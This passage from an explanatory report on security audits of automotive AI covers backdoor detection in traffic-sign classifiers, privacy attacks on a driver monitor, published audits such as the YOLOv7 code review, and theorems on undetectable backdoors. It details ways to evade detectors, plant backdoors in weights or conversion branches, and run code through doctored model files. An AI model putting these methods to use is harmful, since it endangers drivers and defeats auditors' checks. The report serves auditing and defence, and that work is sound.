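A common cut-off is 2. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall below that cut-off by chance, so with 43 classes, 63% of clean models would have at least one false alarm. With a cut-off of 3, the figure would be about 6%. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, so the laboratory trains some clean sign readers and uses them to choose the cut-off. It chose 3 before the audit began, and only the "100 km/h" class falls below that cut-off.

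The search also produces a picture of the suspected trigger, in this case a yellowish patch near the bottom of the sign. Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that such a picture may show a trigger that is smaller than the real one or looks different. The laboratory therefore puts real yellow stickers on printed signs and photographs them. The model classifies 95% of the marked stop signs as "100 km/h".

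An auditor can check the data search and the model search against each other. If the data contains poison but the model search flags no class, the attack may have failed, or the search may have missed its effect. If the model search flags a class but the data search finds no poison, someone may have altered the weights directly, or the supplier may not have handed over all its data.

A trojan could also be an accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these as well. A sign reader that a sticker can fool needs fixing whether the cause was an attack or an accident, though the cause affects whom the carmaker blames.

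*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes two further weaknesses of comparing classes. A class with very distinctive features can stand out even in a clean model and cause a false alarm. A weak trigger, such as one planted with very little poison, may not stand out.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues search only for changes that don't resemble the class's own features. In a simple linear model, the weights for a clean class are a combination of its training images, so excluding the directions of those images leaves nothing, while for the attacker's class it leaves the trigger's contribution. They report that this improved several well-known detectors. The method requires a small set of clean images from every class, which an auditor of a sign reader can easily collect.

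### How often do the detectors work?

Yu and colleagues compared detectors on networks trained to recognise the same 43 classes of German traffic sign. The networks included 720 with backdoors, covering ten kinds of attack and six network designs, and 78 clean ones.

| Detector | What it examines | Backdoored networks detected | Clean networks flagged | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Size of the smallest trigger for each class | 54% | 13% | 73 minutes |
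| FeatureRE | Triggers in the network's internal features | 37% | 14% | 48 minutes |
| MM-BD | How far each class's score can rise above the rest | 41% | 18% | 66 seconds |
| BARBIE | Behaviour of the later layers | 87% | 62% | 60 minutes |
| DQ | Average final-layer weight for each class | 76% | 9% | Under 1 millisecond |
| DFBScanner | Up to 62 measures of the final layer | 99% | 0% | 1 millisecond |

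Neural Cleanse did well against simple patches like the sticker, but missed many backdoors with subtler triggers, such as slight distortions of the whole image. To save time, Yu and colleagues ran the slowest methods only on the suspected target class, and they say this shortcut hardly affected accuracy. An auditor wouldn't know which class to suspect and would have to search all 43.

DFBScanner, their own tool, examines only the weights and constants that produce each class's final score and uses no images. Training on poisoned images tends to raise these values for the attacker's class or distort them in some other way. The tool also detected all 60 sign networks with a backdoor that shifted every class to the next one, leaving no single target class.

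The tool achieved its excellent result after Yu and colleagues tuned the detectors on 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, with the same designs and datasets as the ones they later tested. An auditor facing a supplier's unfamiliar design would have to train a similar collection. In another test, they worked without such a collection by looking for outliers in a batch of mostly clean networks, and found 34 of 36 backdoored sign networks with no false alarms. But a laboratory with only one model to examine has no batch to compare it with. The attacks also poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than the 0.2% in the hypothetical audit.

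An attacker who knew about the tool could usually evade it. When Yu and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the final-layer numbers similar across classes, detection of the backdoored sign networks fell from 99% to 57%. When they took the final layer from a clean network and froze it while planting the backdoor, detection fell to 2.5%. Freezing the layer lowered the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 2 points.

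Both tricks require control of the training process, which a dishonest supplier has but a labeller who can only alter images and labels doesn't. A clean scan is therefore fairly reassuring if the carmaker trusts the supplier and worries about its contractors, but it means very little if the carmaker distrusts the supplier.

The largest long-running evaluation was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams competed to detect backdoors in models they hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. In February 2021, three teams using trigger reconstruction scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 on the same image classifiers. On object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them,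 one team scored 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023.

The final report came out in 2026, but these rounds are several years old, and none of the models were driving systems. The spread from 0.61 to 0.93 suggests that the team's skill matters as much as the general method. One team's detectors did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that a detector works on models like the one under test.

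Published scores can also make a detector look better than it is. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) points out that many detectors find few of the backdoored classes but still have high accuracy, because most classes are clean. If one class out of 43 is backdoored, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of about 97.7%.

The choice of test models matters too. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) used 288 models, with attacks that caused objects to be misclassified, missed or detected where there were none. It kept only backdoors that cut the model's detection score from above 0.6 to below 0.05 when the trigger was present. This excluded attacks that work only one time in three, which could still cause a crash.

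Physical attacks may be somewhat easier to detect than digital ones. A backdoor triggered by a roadside sticker has to tolerate variations in its trigger. According to a theoretical analysis by one of the TrojAI teams, a backdoor with that tolerance is more detectable because it changes the model's behaviour on more inputs.

### Poisoning a test copy on purpose

The laboratory doesn't yet know whether the supplier's own checks would have caught the contractor. To find out, it sets up a copy of the supplier's data and training system and adds poisoned data to it through an ordinary labeller's account. One senior manager knows about the test, but the staff who check the data don't. Afterwards the laboratory deletes the poisoned data and any model trained on it.

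It submits 300 poisoned images of three kinds, with these results:

| Kind of poison | Images submitted | Images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Files altered after approval | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs labelled "100 km/h" | 100 | 62 |
| Correctly labelled signs with a subtle alteration and a sticker | 100 | 4 |

The separate rates show that the supplier's hash checks work, its label checks miss some poison and it has almost no defence against poison with correct labels. The supplier would learn very little from the overall rate of 55% alone.

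The laboratory then trains on the poisoned data that got through, to see whether it is enough to plant a backdoor. It also makes 20 backdoored copies of the sign reader with various triggers and runs its detectors on them. If trigger reconstruction finds 18 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. This is still better evidence for this model than a published rate for other networks. Training 20 copies of a small sign reader is cheap, but training 20 copies of an end-to-end driving model could cost more than the rest of the audit.

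An auditor can also use a poisoned copy in the privacy tests. Wen and colleagues cite research in which poisoning made a model memorise more of its training data, which helped attackers infer whether particular records were in that data and extract records from it. A labeller could therefore poison the data to expose the volunteers.

### Could someone identify the volunteers?

The laboratory begins its tests of the driver monitor with membership inference. It uses 10,000 clips from the supplier's training data and 10,000 that the supplier left out of training. The two sets were recorded with the same cameras but show different volunteers. If the left-out clips came from another camera, the test might only detect the difference between cameras, not whether a clip was used in training.

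Models trained with and without a given clip show what confidence to expect in each case. For the confidence that the supplier's model gives, the laboratory calculates

ratio = P(this confidence, if trained with the clip) ÷ P(this confidence, if trained without it)

A high ratio suggests that the clip was in the training data. The result depends heavily on the threshold the laboratory sets for flagging a clip.

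| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Training clips flagged (true positives) | 6,000 of 10,000 | 300 of 10,000 |
| Left-out clips flagged (false positives) | 4,000 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 60% | 97% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 51.5% |

The strict test's overall accuracy is barely better than chance, but it identifies 300 clips almost with certainty. The people in those clips have lost their privacy, however well the model protects everyone else. The loose test has higher overall accuracy but leaves real doubt about every clip it flags. The laboratory therefore reports the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is 3% at 0.1% for this model. Its limit for the true-positive rate was 0.5%, so the model fails.

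The 97% applies only when half the clips tested are from the training set. An attacker might search a million clips, of which the supplier used 10,000 for training. The strict cut-off would then flag the same 300 training clips and about 990 others, so only 23% of the flags would be correct. An attacker who already suspected a particular person would be in a stronger position.

The laboratory also needs many left-out clips. With only 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to one false positive, far too few to measure the rate reliably.

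Planted marker records give a cleaner test, but the supplier has to add them before training. The laboratory makes 2,000 artificial clips, each with a computer-generated face, and chooses 1,000 at random for the training data. After training, it tries to identify which ones were used. Because the selection was random, there is no systematic difference between the two groups beforehand. Models memorise unusual records more easily, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the risk for a typical volunteer.

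An auditor can also use markers to detect a false claim of differential privacy. Under a guarantee of ε = 1, the attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e (about 2.72) times the false-positive rate. If the laboratory flags 300 of the 1,000 included markers and 10 of the 1,000 others, the ratio is 30. The true ε is then about 3.4 (the natural logarithm of 30) or more, allowing for some sampling error. A low ratio doesn't confirm the claim, because the laboratory's attack may simply have been weak.

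### Trying to reconstruct a face

The laboratory next attempts model inversion with full access to the weights. Because it has the training data, it can compare each reconstruction with the real images. It also needs a control, since an image generator can produce a convincing face that contains no information from the model.

For each of 100 reconstructed faces, the auditor finds the closest match among the training volunteers and the closest among an equal number of left-out volunteers, then records which of the two is closer to the reconstruction. If the training volunteer is closer 52 times, that is about what chance would produce, but 85 times means the model is leaking information about the training volunteers. People should also check the best matches by eye.

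A failed inversion attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021), which presents the security company's tool for testing models with black-box access, describes inversion as fragile and dependent on careful tuning. The tool first copies the model through queries, then inverts the copy. On handwritten digits, it reconstructed zeros fairly well but turned a rotated 2 into something like a 9. The laboratory therefore also tests its method on a model that it has deliberately made to leak training data. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the supplier's model is not evidence of safety.

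In September 2025, a team from the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy published a way to automate such tests. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter et al., 2025) describes software that runs an inversion attack repeatedly against each class of a model. A vision-language model then captions every reconstructed image. The software calculates four scores from the images and captions, averages them, and rates the model as low risk below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65% and high risk above that.

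The table gives their results for a model that recognises five kinds of military vehicle. In the second test, they trained the image generator and the captioning models on the private vehicle images, to represent an unusually well-informed attacker.

| Score | What it measures | First test | Well-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | How often a separate classifier puts the reconstruction in the right class | 100% | 97% |
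| Feature loss | How often the caption reveals the class | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | How often a vision-language model picks the right class from a list | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | Accuracy on the private data of a copy tuned with the reconstructions | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | Overall risk | 40.9% | 46.0% |

The separate classifier recognised every reconstruction in the first test, but the captions seldom revealed the vehicle. This supports Ho and colleagues' finding that a second classifier can greatly overstate what a person would see.

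The risk ratings are less dependable because they vary with the attack used. On a set of everyday images, a VGG16 network scored 69.0% (high risk) with one attack and 60.7% (medium risk) with another, which took 48 hours. The network's security was the same in both tests, so an auditor should report the worst result and name the attack that produced it.

The pipeline also measures the wrong thing for a driver monitor. All four scores reflect how much a reconstruction reveals about a class, so a clear picture of a generic driver drinking would count as high risk even if it exposed no volunteer. Shumaker and colleagues were worried instead that an enemy might learn what a captured military model was for. The laboratory can reuse their automation, but it should also compare the reconstructions with the training images.

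### Ratings, fixes and retests

Alagarswamy and colleagues grade their requirements with the risk levels of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Those levels depend on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The researchers suggest that a traffic sign reader might receive the lowest level, A, if its output helps regulate the car's speed. The same backdoor would matter less in a car that only displays the sign to the driver.

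How often a situation arises is a poor guide to risk when an attacker can create it at will. Stop signs with yellow stickers may be rare today, but an attacker could make them common within a week. The laboratory therefore replaces frequency with the effort an attack would take, and rates its four findings as follows.

| Finding | Rating | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in "100 km/h" | Critical | Remove the contractor's images and retrain from a trusted starting point | Repeat the trigger search for all 43 classes and photograph signs with real stickers |
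| Former contractor can still log in | High | Close the account and review every change it made | Try to log in, and check other leavers' accounts |
| Correctly labelled poison gets past the checks | High | Inspect stickered signs and search each label for unusual groups | Submit new poison that the supplier hasn't seen |
| 3% of training clips identifiable | Medium | Retrain with a method that memorises less | Repeat the test on all clips, with an improved attack |

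The supplier might prefer to repair the sign reader instead of retraining it. SEAM, one of the methods Reese and colleagues describe, trains the model on randomly labelled images until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small clean dataset. But they consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that no trace of the backdoor remains.

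TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cut the sticker's success rate from 95% to 4% and accuracy from 98% to 96%, its fidelity would be (91 ÷ 95) × (96 ÷ 98), or about 0.94. Even with that high score, the car would still misread one in 25 stop signs with the sticker. For a car, the laboratory should set separate limits for accuracy and attack success.

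Deleting the 300 exposed clips and retraining may not solve the privacy problem. Wen and colleagues cite a finding known as the privacy onion effect, in which removing the most unusual records can expose others. The retest therefore covers all the clips, including those that seemed safe before.

The laboratory keeps the original pass marks for the retest but changes the attacks. If it reused the same poisoned data and triggers, the supplier could pass by learning to recognise them.

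### Which updates should reopen the audit?

Since Regulation 155 leaves the status of retraining open, the carmaker should settle it in its contract. A workable rule is to repeat only the tests whose results the retraining could have affected.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New menus or warning sounds, same weights | Confirm the hash of the weights |
| Retraining with more data from the same sources | Automatic searches of the data and the model, and the membership test |
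| New labelling company, labelling program or data source | The same, plus tracing, access checks and a new poisoning exercise |
| New pre-trained model or network design | All model tests, with newly trained clean and backdoored copies to set the cut-offs |
| Sign reader gains control of the car's speed | Severity ratings and pass marks, even if the weights are the same |
| Suspected break-in or dishonest employee | Everything that person could have reached |

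Retraining a model, even on familiar data, creates a privacy risk that testing the new version alone would miss. Wen and colleagues describe an attack called Updates-Leak, which compares a model's outputs before and after an update to reconstruct the data used for the update. A car owner who keeps the old software has both versions. If the supplier adds clips of 20 new volunteers to the driver monitor's training data, the laboratory should test what someone could learn about those volunteers by comparing the two versions.

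## What have published audits found?

Published audits are much narrower than the hypothetical one above. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the code of YOLOv7, a popular object detector, and found serious flaws. A German team tried out three audit requirements on a sign reader it had built, and the model failed one of them. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited two of Waymo's safety programmes, and Waymo reported that both met the industry's guidance. None of the three accounts describes a search for a backdoor in a model's weights or an attempt to recover training data.

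| Audit | Who ordered it | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 code | Trail of Bits itself | Source code, papers and user documentation | Four engineer-weeks |
| German sign reader | BSI | Complete, because the team built the model | Part of a project lasting about a year |
| Waymo's programmes | Waymo | Policy documents, interviews and a site visit | "Several months" |

### The code of an object detector

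Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan released YOLOv7 as academic software, and other programmers had made more than 3,000 copies of its repository by late 2023. Trail of Bits acknowledges in *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* that academic prototypes are not meant for production, but it reviewed YOLOv7 because businesses had adopted it anyway. The company mentions autonomous vehicles as a use of YOLO models but names no carmaker that uses YOLOv7.

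*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage audit. Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on a threat model, and two others spent another two engineer-weeks reading the code and running automatic scanners on it. Six scenarios in the threat model involve a compromised dataset, including the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues had shown to be cheap.

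The code reviewers reported 12 problems and rated five high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. They concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. The code did little to check files from outside sources and had no unit tests, which are small automatic tests for mistakes in individual functions.

### From a downloaded file to poisoned data

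Any of the five high-severity flaws could let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer. For example, a developer might download pre-trained weights as a starting point for a pedestrian detector. YOLOv7 stores models as Python pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding a saved object. Those instructions can include any command, so a doctored file can run an attacker's program while the model loads.

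Crighton and colleagues describe a scenario in which the program sends the developer's login details to the attacker. The model then loads correctly, and the developer notices nothing. The attacker could use those details to relabel images in the company's storage or replace the finished weights.

Configuration files created a similar risk. YOLOv7 reads the network's layout from a text file, and its code executed parts of that text as Python without checking them. The reviewers showed how an attacker could replace a list of numbers with code that opens a command line on the computer. A careful developer might spot this in a text file, but an attacker could also put the code inside a file of pre-trained weights, where it would be much harder to see.

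A second text file tells the program where to find the training images and, if they are missing, where to download them. If the download entry is not a web address for a zip file, the program runs it as a command. A developer who used someone else's dataset file could therefore give an attacker control of the computer before training began.

An attacker who got in by any of these routes could do more than a dishonest labeller, because they could change the images, labels, training code and weights. They would therefore have less need for subtly poisoned data with correct labels. The remedies are ordinary software security measures. Crighton and colleagues recommend using a file format that cannot carry commands, verifying downloaded weights with checksums, and replacing the functions that run text from outside files as code.

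YOLOv7's auditors gave only a low severity rating to the flaw most directly connected with data poisoning. The model's instructions linked to Microsoft COCO, a standard image dataset, over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the developer's network could intercept the download and substitute other images without running any commands on the developer's computer. A carmaker might reasonably rate this flaw higher, because one poisoned dataset could affect every car that runs the resulting model.

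### A model that changes on deployment

One medium-severity finding is relevant to anyone searching for backdoors. Before deployment, YOLOv7 converts a model to another format by tracing, or running the model once on a sample input and recording each operation. If the model has branches, such as one set of layers for dark images and another for bright ones, tracing records only the branch used for the sample. Trail of Bits generated an input that produced different outputs in the original and traced models.

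YOLOv7 uses a random image as the sample for tracing. An attacker who could write part of the model's code might put a backdoor in a branch that runs only on images that look like random noise. The original model would pass every test because it would never use that branch on a real photograph, but the traced model would use it on every image.

In the hypothetical audit, an auditor who repeated the conversion and compared hashes could get a perfect match and still miss the backdoor, because the conversion itself would have activated it. The auditor would have to run the trigger search on the converted model.

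### What the YOLOv7 reviewers left out

Crighton and colleagues did not search trained weights for backdoors, poison a dataset to see whether the model learned a trigger, or attempt model inversion. A code review could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The reviewers lacked time to compare every part of the network with the papers that define it.

The reviewers rated 11 of the 12 flaws as difficult to exploit, which they define as requiring privileged access, complex technical knowledge or a further weakness. The exception was a bug that crashes the program when a traced model receives an image of an invalid size. The reviewers imagine an attacker using it to disable an autonomous vehicle. However, someone at the roadside cannot change the size of the images a car's camera produces, so this attacker would also need access to the car's software.

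The flaws were still in the code on 15 November 2023, when Trail of Bits published its findings. The company had contacted YOLOv7's maintainers four times since May without a reply, and had proposed a fix for the configuration-file flaw. Anyone using YOLOv7 now should check the current code for each flaw.

### A trial audit of a sign reader

The German project AIMobilityAuditPrep aimed to write requirements for AI in cars and to find out whether an auditor could apply them. According to BSI (2022), the project was needed because suitable standards and test methods for AI-specific risks did not exist. Alagarswamy and colleagues wrote 50 requirements, partly by adapting the safety standard ISO 26262. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explanations of a model's decisions, external monitoring and documentation.

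The team considered ten driving functions for its trial and shortlisted three. It chose a traffic sign assistant because that was the simplest to test, although lane keeping and detecting other road users matter more for safety. The model was a ResNet-18, a common network design, trained on public images of 43 kinds of German road sign. It classified only images already cropped to a sign, so the trial did not cover the software that finds signs in a full camera image.

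The slides *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) report that the model's accuracy on ordinary images is above 99% and give exact counts for the tests under difficult conditions.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable performance in the worst case | 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain | 2,031 correct (78.7%); pass mark 90% | Fail |
| The same, with a different worst case | 2,580 images altered by an evasion attack | 552 correct (21.4%); pass mark 90% | Fail |
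| Independent training, test and evaluation data | Inspection of code and documentation | Three separate datasets | Pass |
| Explainable decisions | Heat maps for 60 images of each kind of sign | The centre of the image mattered most | Pass |

With 2,580 images, the margin of error on the rain result is about 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the model's failure. But the team chose the 90% pass mark as an example. Image-processing software drew the rain, and heavier or lighter drops would have given a different score. The team also trained the model without artificially altered images, and a carmaker that included rainy ones would probably get a better result.

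The evasion attack, known as projected gradient descent, changes an image x in small steps:

x ← P(x + α × sign(∇ₓL(f(x; w), y)))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and α sets the size of the step. P then pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original. Alagarswamy and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 but did not specify how they measured the distance, so it is hard to judge whether a person would notice the changes or to compare the 21.4% with results from other studies. They note that this attack alters image files directly and that tests of physical attacks, such as changes to the sign itself, are more important.

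Passing these two checks would not rule out poisoning. If a labeller had added mislabelled stop signs with yellow squares only to the training data, the three datasets would still have been separate. The heat maps showed that the model relied on the sign and not the background, but a backdoored model would probably do the same on any image without a trigger.

Data in separate files may not be independent. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting images from one video scene into different datasets, because a model could then score well by recognising a scene it had already learned. Von Twickel wrote that the datasets "appear independent", which is more cautious than the formal verdict.

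Alagarswamy and colleagues describe data poisoning as a threat but report no tests for it. They left privacy out of scope, so they did not attempt model inversion.

Three of the paper's eight authors worked for ZF, a supplier that develops automated-driving systems. ZF therefore helped write requirements that auditors might one day apply to its own products. Its engineers know how such systems work in practice, but the company has a reason to prefer tests that its products can pass. Little was at stake in the trial, because nobody was selling the model and the team reported its failures openly.

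### The outcome of AIMobilityAudit

BSI and its partners had planned a larger second project from the start. According to eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, they intended to test the requirements on two driving functions and then write a technical guideline that could support UN rules. B2B Cyber Security reported that ZF's AI laboratory would carry out this follow-up, AIMobilityAudit, by September 2024, with BSI as the client and TÜV Informationstechnik as a partner. In June 2023, with the project under way, von Twickel said its aims included auditing industry-grade systems and testing how well current defences work.

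The main public result seems to be a guideline, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). BSI presented it to the UN working party GRVA in January 2025, according to the agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. The UN listing does not name the project behind the guideline, but *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, credits AIMobilityAudit with a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems, which closely matches the guideline's title.

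A process for deriving tests is useful, but auditors still have to set the pass marks, so two laboratories could follow it correctly and choose different ones for the same sign reader. Neither ADVISORI nor the UN listing gives test results for an industry-grade system, so the only measured results described here come from the small model in the first project.

BSI has since proposed a framework for auditing AI. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the agency published a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August. The draft is for providers and operators of all kinds of AI, so carmakers would still need tests designed for driving.

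### Waymo's safety programmes

Only the Waymo audits involved a company that carries passengers in driverless cars. Waymo announced the results in November 2025 and said it was the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both its safety case and its remote assistance.

For the safety case, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies on how to make safety claims, find evidence for them and manage the whole process. It also interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. It compared the programme with a best-practice guide to assessing safety cases from the industry consortium AVSC, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structured arguments of this kind. According to Waymo, the programme followed all of AVSC's guidance and met the requirements of the ISO standard.

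In Waymo's remote assistance programme, a car in an unusual situation can request information from a person, though Waymo says the car stays in control and doesn't rely solely on the answer. TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo trains the remote staff and spent several days watching them work. Waymo reports that the programme followed AVSC's guidance on remote assistance.

A company can manage a safety case well and still base it on a poisoned model. An auditor of the programme would check that the company had attached test results to each claim and had them reviewed, but a backdoored detector could produce good results in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

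Waymo's announcement does not mention training data, poisoning or model inversion. TÜV SÜD may have asked about these topics in confidence, and Waymo's own security staff may test for such attacks, but the announcement gives no evidence either way. It also omits how many auditors took part and whether they asked for corrections before confirming that the programmes met the guidance. Waymo says that the remote assistance audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor", which is a much broader conclusion than a review of one programme can support.

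### How much public evidence is there?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend that auditors validate a model's design, test its robustness within the whole system and check whether its defences work. Of the three audits, only the German trial measured a model's robustness, and it tested a classifier on its own, not a complete driving system.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues also suggest that measuring a model's ordinary accuracy indirectly tests for poisoning. It is a much weaker test for backdoors, as the *BadNets* results showed. The German model's accuracy of over 99% is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

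Guidance and commercial services have grown faster than published findings. The French PRISSMA project ran from 2021 to 2024 and produced the requirements by Régnier and colleagues. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) uses an automotive AI system to show how an auditor could match duties in the EU AI Act to checks on data, models, processes and finished products. TÜV Rheinland sells audits based on ISO/PAS 8800 and expects developers to support their safety claims with documents and results from datasets, models, testing and monitoring. Such an audit could include a search for poisoned data, but the public could not learn from the certificate alone whether it did.

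Carmakers may have commissioned audits and kept them confidential to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers exploit an unrepaired backdoor. Such secrecy is often reasonable, but it can give outsiders a distorted picture. Trail of Bits published its most damaging findings about software it had chosen itself, and the German team published failures by a model that nobody sold, while the favourable results for Waymo came from the company itself. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with companies publishing good results and withholding bad ones.

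The published audits are too few to show how common backdoors are in cars, and none appears to have searched a production vehicle's models for them. Even 30 audits that found no backdoors, using a detector that never missed one, would only make a rate above about 10% unlikely. If one production model in ten had a backdoor, there would still be a 4% chance of finding none in 30 models (0.9³⁰).

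## What can an audit not establish?

Suppose a laboratory tests a traffic-sign model on 3,000 images and it reads every one correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million images would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure.

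The calculation holds only if the laboratory picked the images independently and at random from the conditions in which the car will drive. Three thousand frames from ten drives may be closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000. Tests on summer roads give no limit for driving in snow.

### A limit for accidents, not for attacks

Suppose the model has a backdoor that works on 95% of stop signs with a certain sticker, and that one ordinary road image in ten million shows such a sign. The backdoor then adds about one failure per ten million images, far below the 0.1% limit. The chance that a random sample includes at least one trigger is 0.03% for 3,000 images and about 10% for a million.

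The laboratory's limit is correct as an average over ordinary driving, but an attacker chooses where the trigger appears. Once someone puts the sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction, the model misreads that sign 95% of the time.

The laboratory could add stickers itself, but it could not try them all. On an image 32 pixels square, a patch of four by four pixels can go in 841 places. With eight possible colours for each pixel, that makes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations, which would take about 7,500 years to test at a million a second. In practice, the laboratory does not have to test every combination, because backdoors often respond to patterns similar to the trigger, and a laboratory that has the model's weights can use them to search for triggers. But it still has to decide what kind of trigger to look for, and a search for stickers would miss a backdoor that responds to two cars overtaking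 at once.

A failure on a stickered sign does not prove that a model has a backdoor. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two models to recognise German road signs, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Both coped well with rotation and simple changes of brightness but very badly with stickers, although nobody had planted a backdoor in either. Passing separate tests also did not guarantee passing them in combination. One robustness score was 94.7% for shifted images and 93.0% for rescaled ones, but 85.5% for images that were both shifted and rescaled.

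Mathematical verification can prove that a model's answer stays the same for every change of a certain kind to its input. But Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues note that these methods don't yet scale to the large networks used in practice, and mostly cover small changes to individual pixels.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would go undetected even with a perfect choice of tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can slightly alter any input so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable, in the paper's sense, if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes programs that would take astronomically long, such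 as one that tries every possible key. The paper's theorems cover all efficient programs, including those that nobody has written yet, whereas the published scores for tools such as Neural Cleanse apply only to those tools.

For examiners with black-box access, the proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The supplier gives the model an extra component, which treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. In a photograph, for example, the signature could be stored in the last digit of each pixel's brightness, where nobody would see it. The component overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

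If one candidate signature in 2¹²⁸ is valid, an examiner who sent a trillion images a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten billion of triggering the backdoor. The method works on any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

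An examiner with the weights could notice the extra component, because this construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore give two others that withstand white-box examination, both for networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. An honest supplier draws the weights of each hidden unit from a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. In one of the constructions, the dishonest supplier makes it slightly wider along a secret direction v:

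honest: N(0, I)  backdoored: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here N(0, C) is a bell curve centred on zero with spread C, I stands for an equal spread in all directions, and θ sets the size of the extra spread. Adding a multiple of v to an image strengthens many hidden units together and changes the model's answer. To detect the backdoor, an examiner would have to solve sparse PCA, a problem researchers believe is infeasible at suitable sizes. The other construction similarly relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography.

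In both cases the supplier can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The examiner cannot detect the tampering, even by inspecting the weights, the data and the random numbers themselves.

### Do the theorems apply to driving networks?

The black-box theorem applies at least to the models in a car that classify things. If a supplier refuses to share the weights of such a model, no feasible number of queries can rule out a backdoor. The 2022 white-box theorems don't cover ordinary driving networks, which have many layers, all of them normally trained. Three papers from 2026 try to extend the white-box results to these networks.

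*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the proof to deep networks, but the first layer must still be random and untrained. Its backdoor also causes a different fault, in which two distinct inputs produce almost the same output. The paper also points out that, in the 2022 lattice construction, an outsider without the key can find alterations that work even better than the supplier's, so the key gives the supplier no real advantage.

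Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied the networks most similar to those in cars in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They altered the weights of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including some for German road signs, and added random noise to hide the change. On road signs, the backdoor's trigger worked 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the network. Across all their image sets, three detectors scored an average of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

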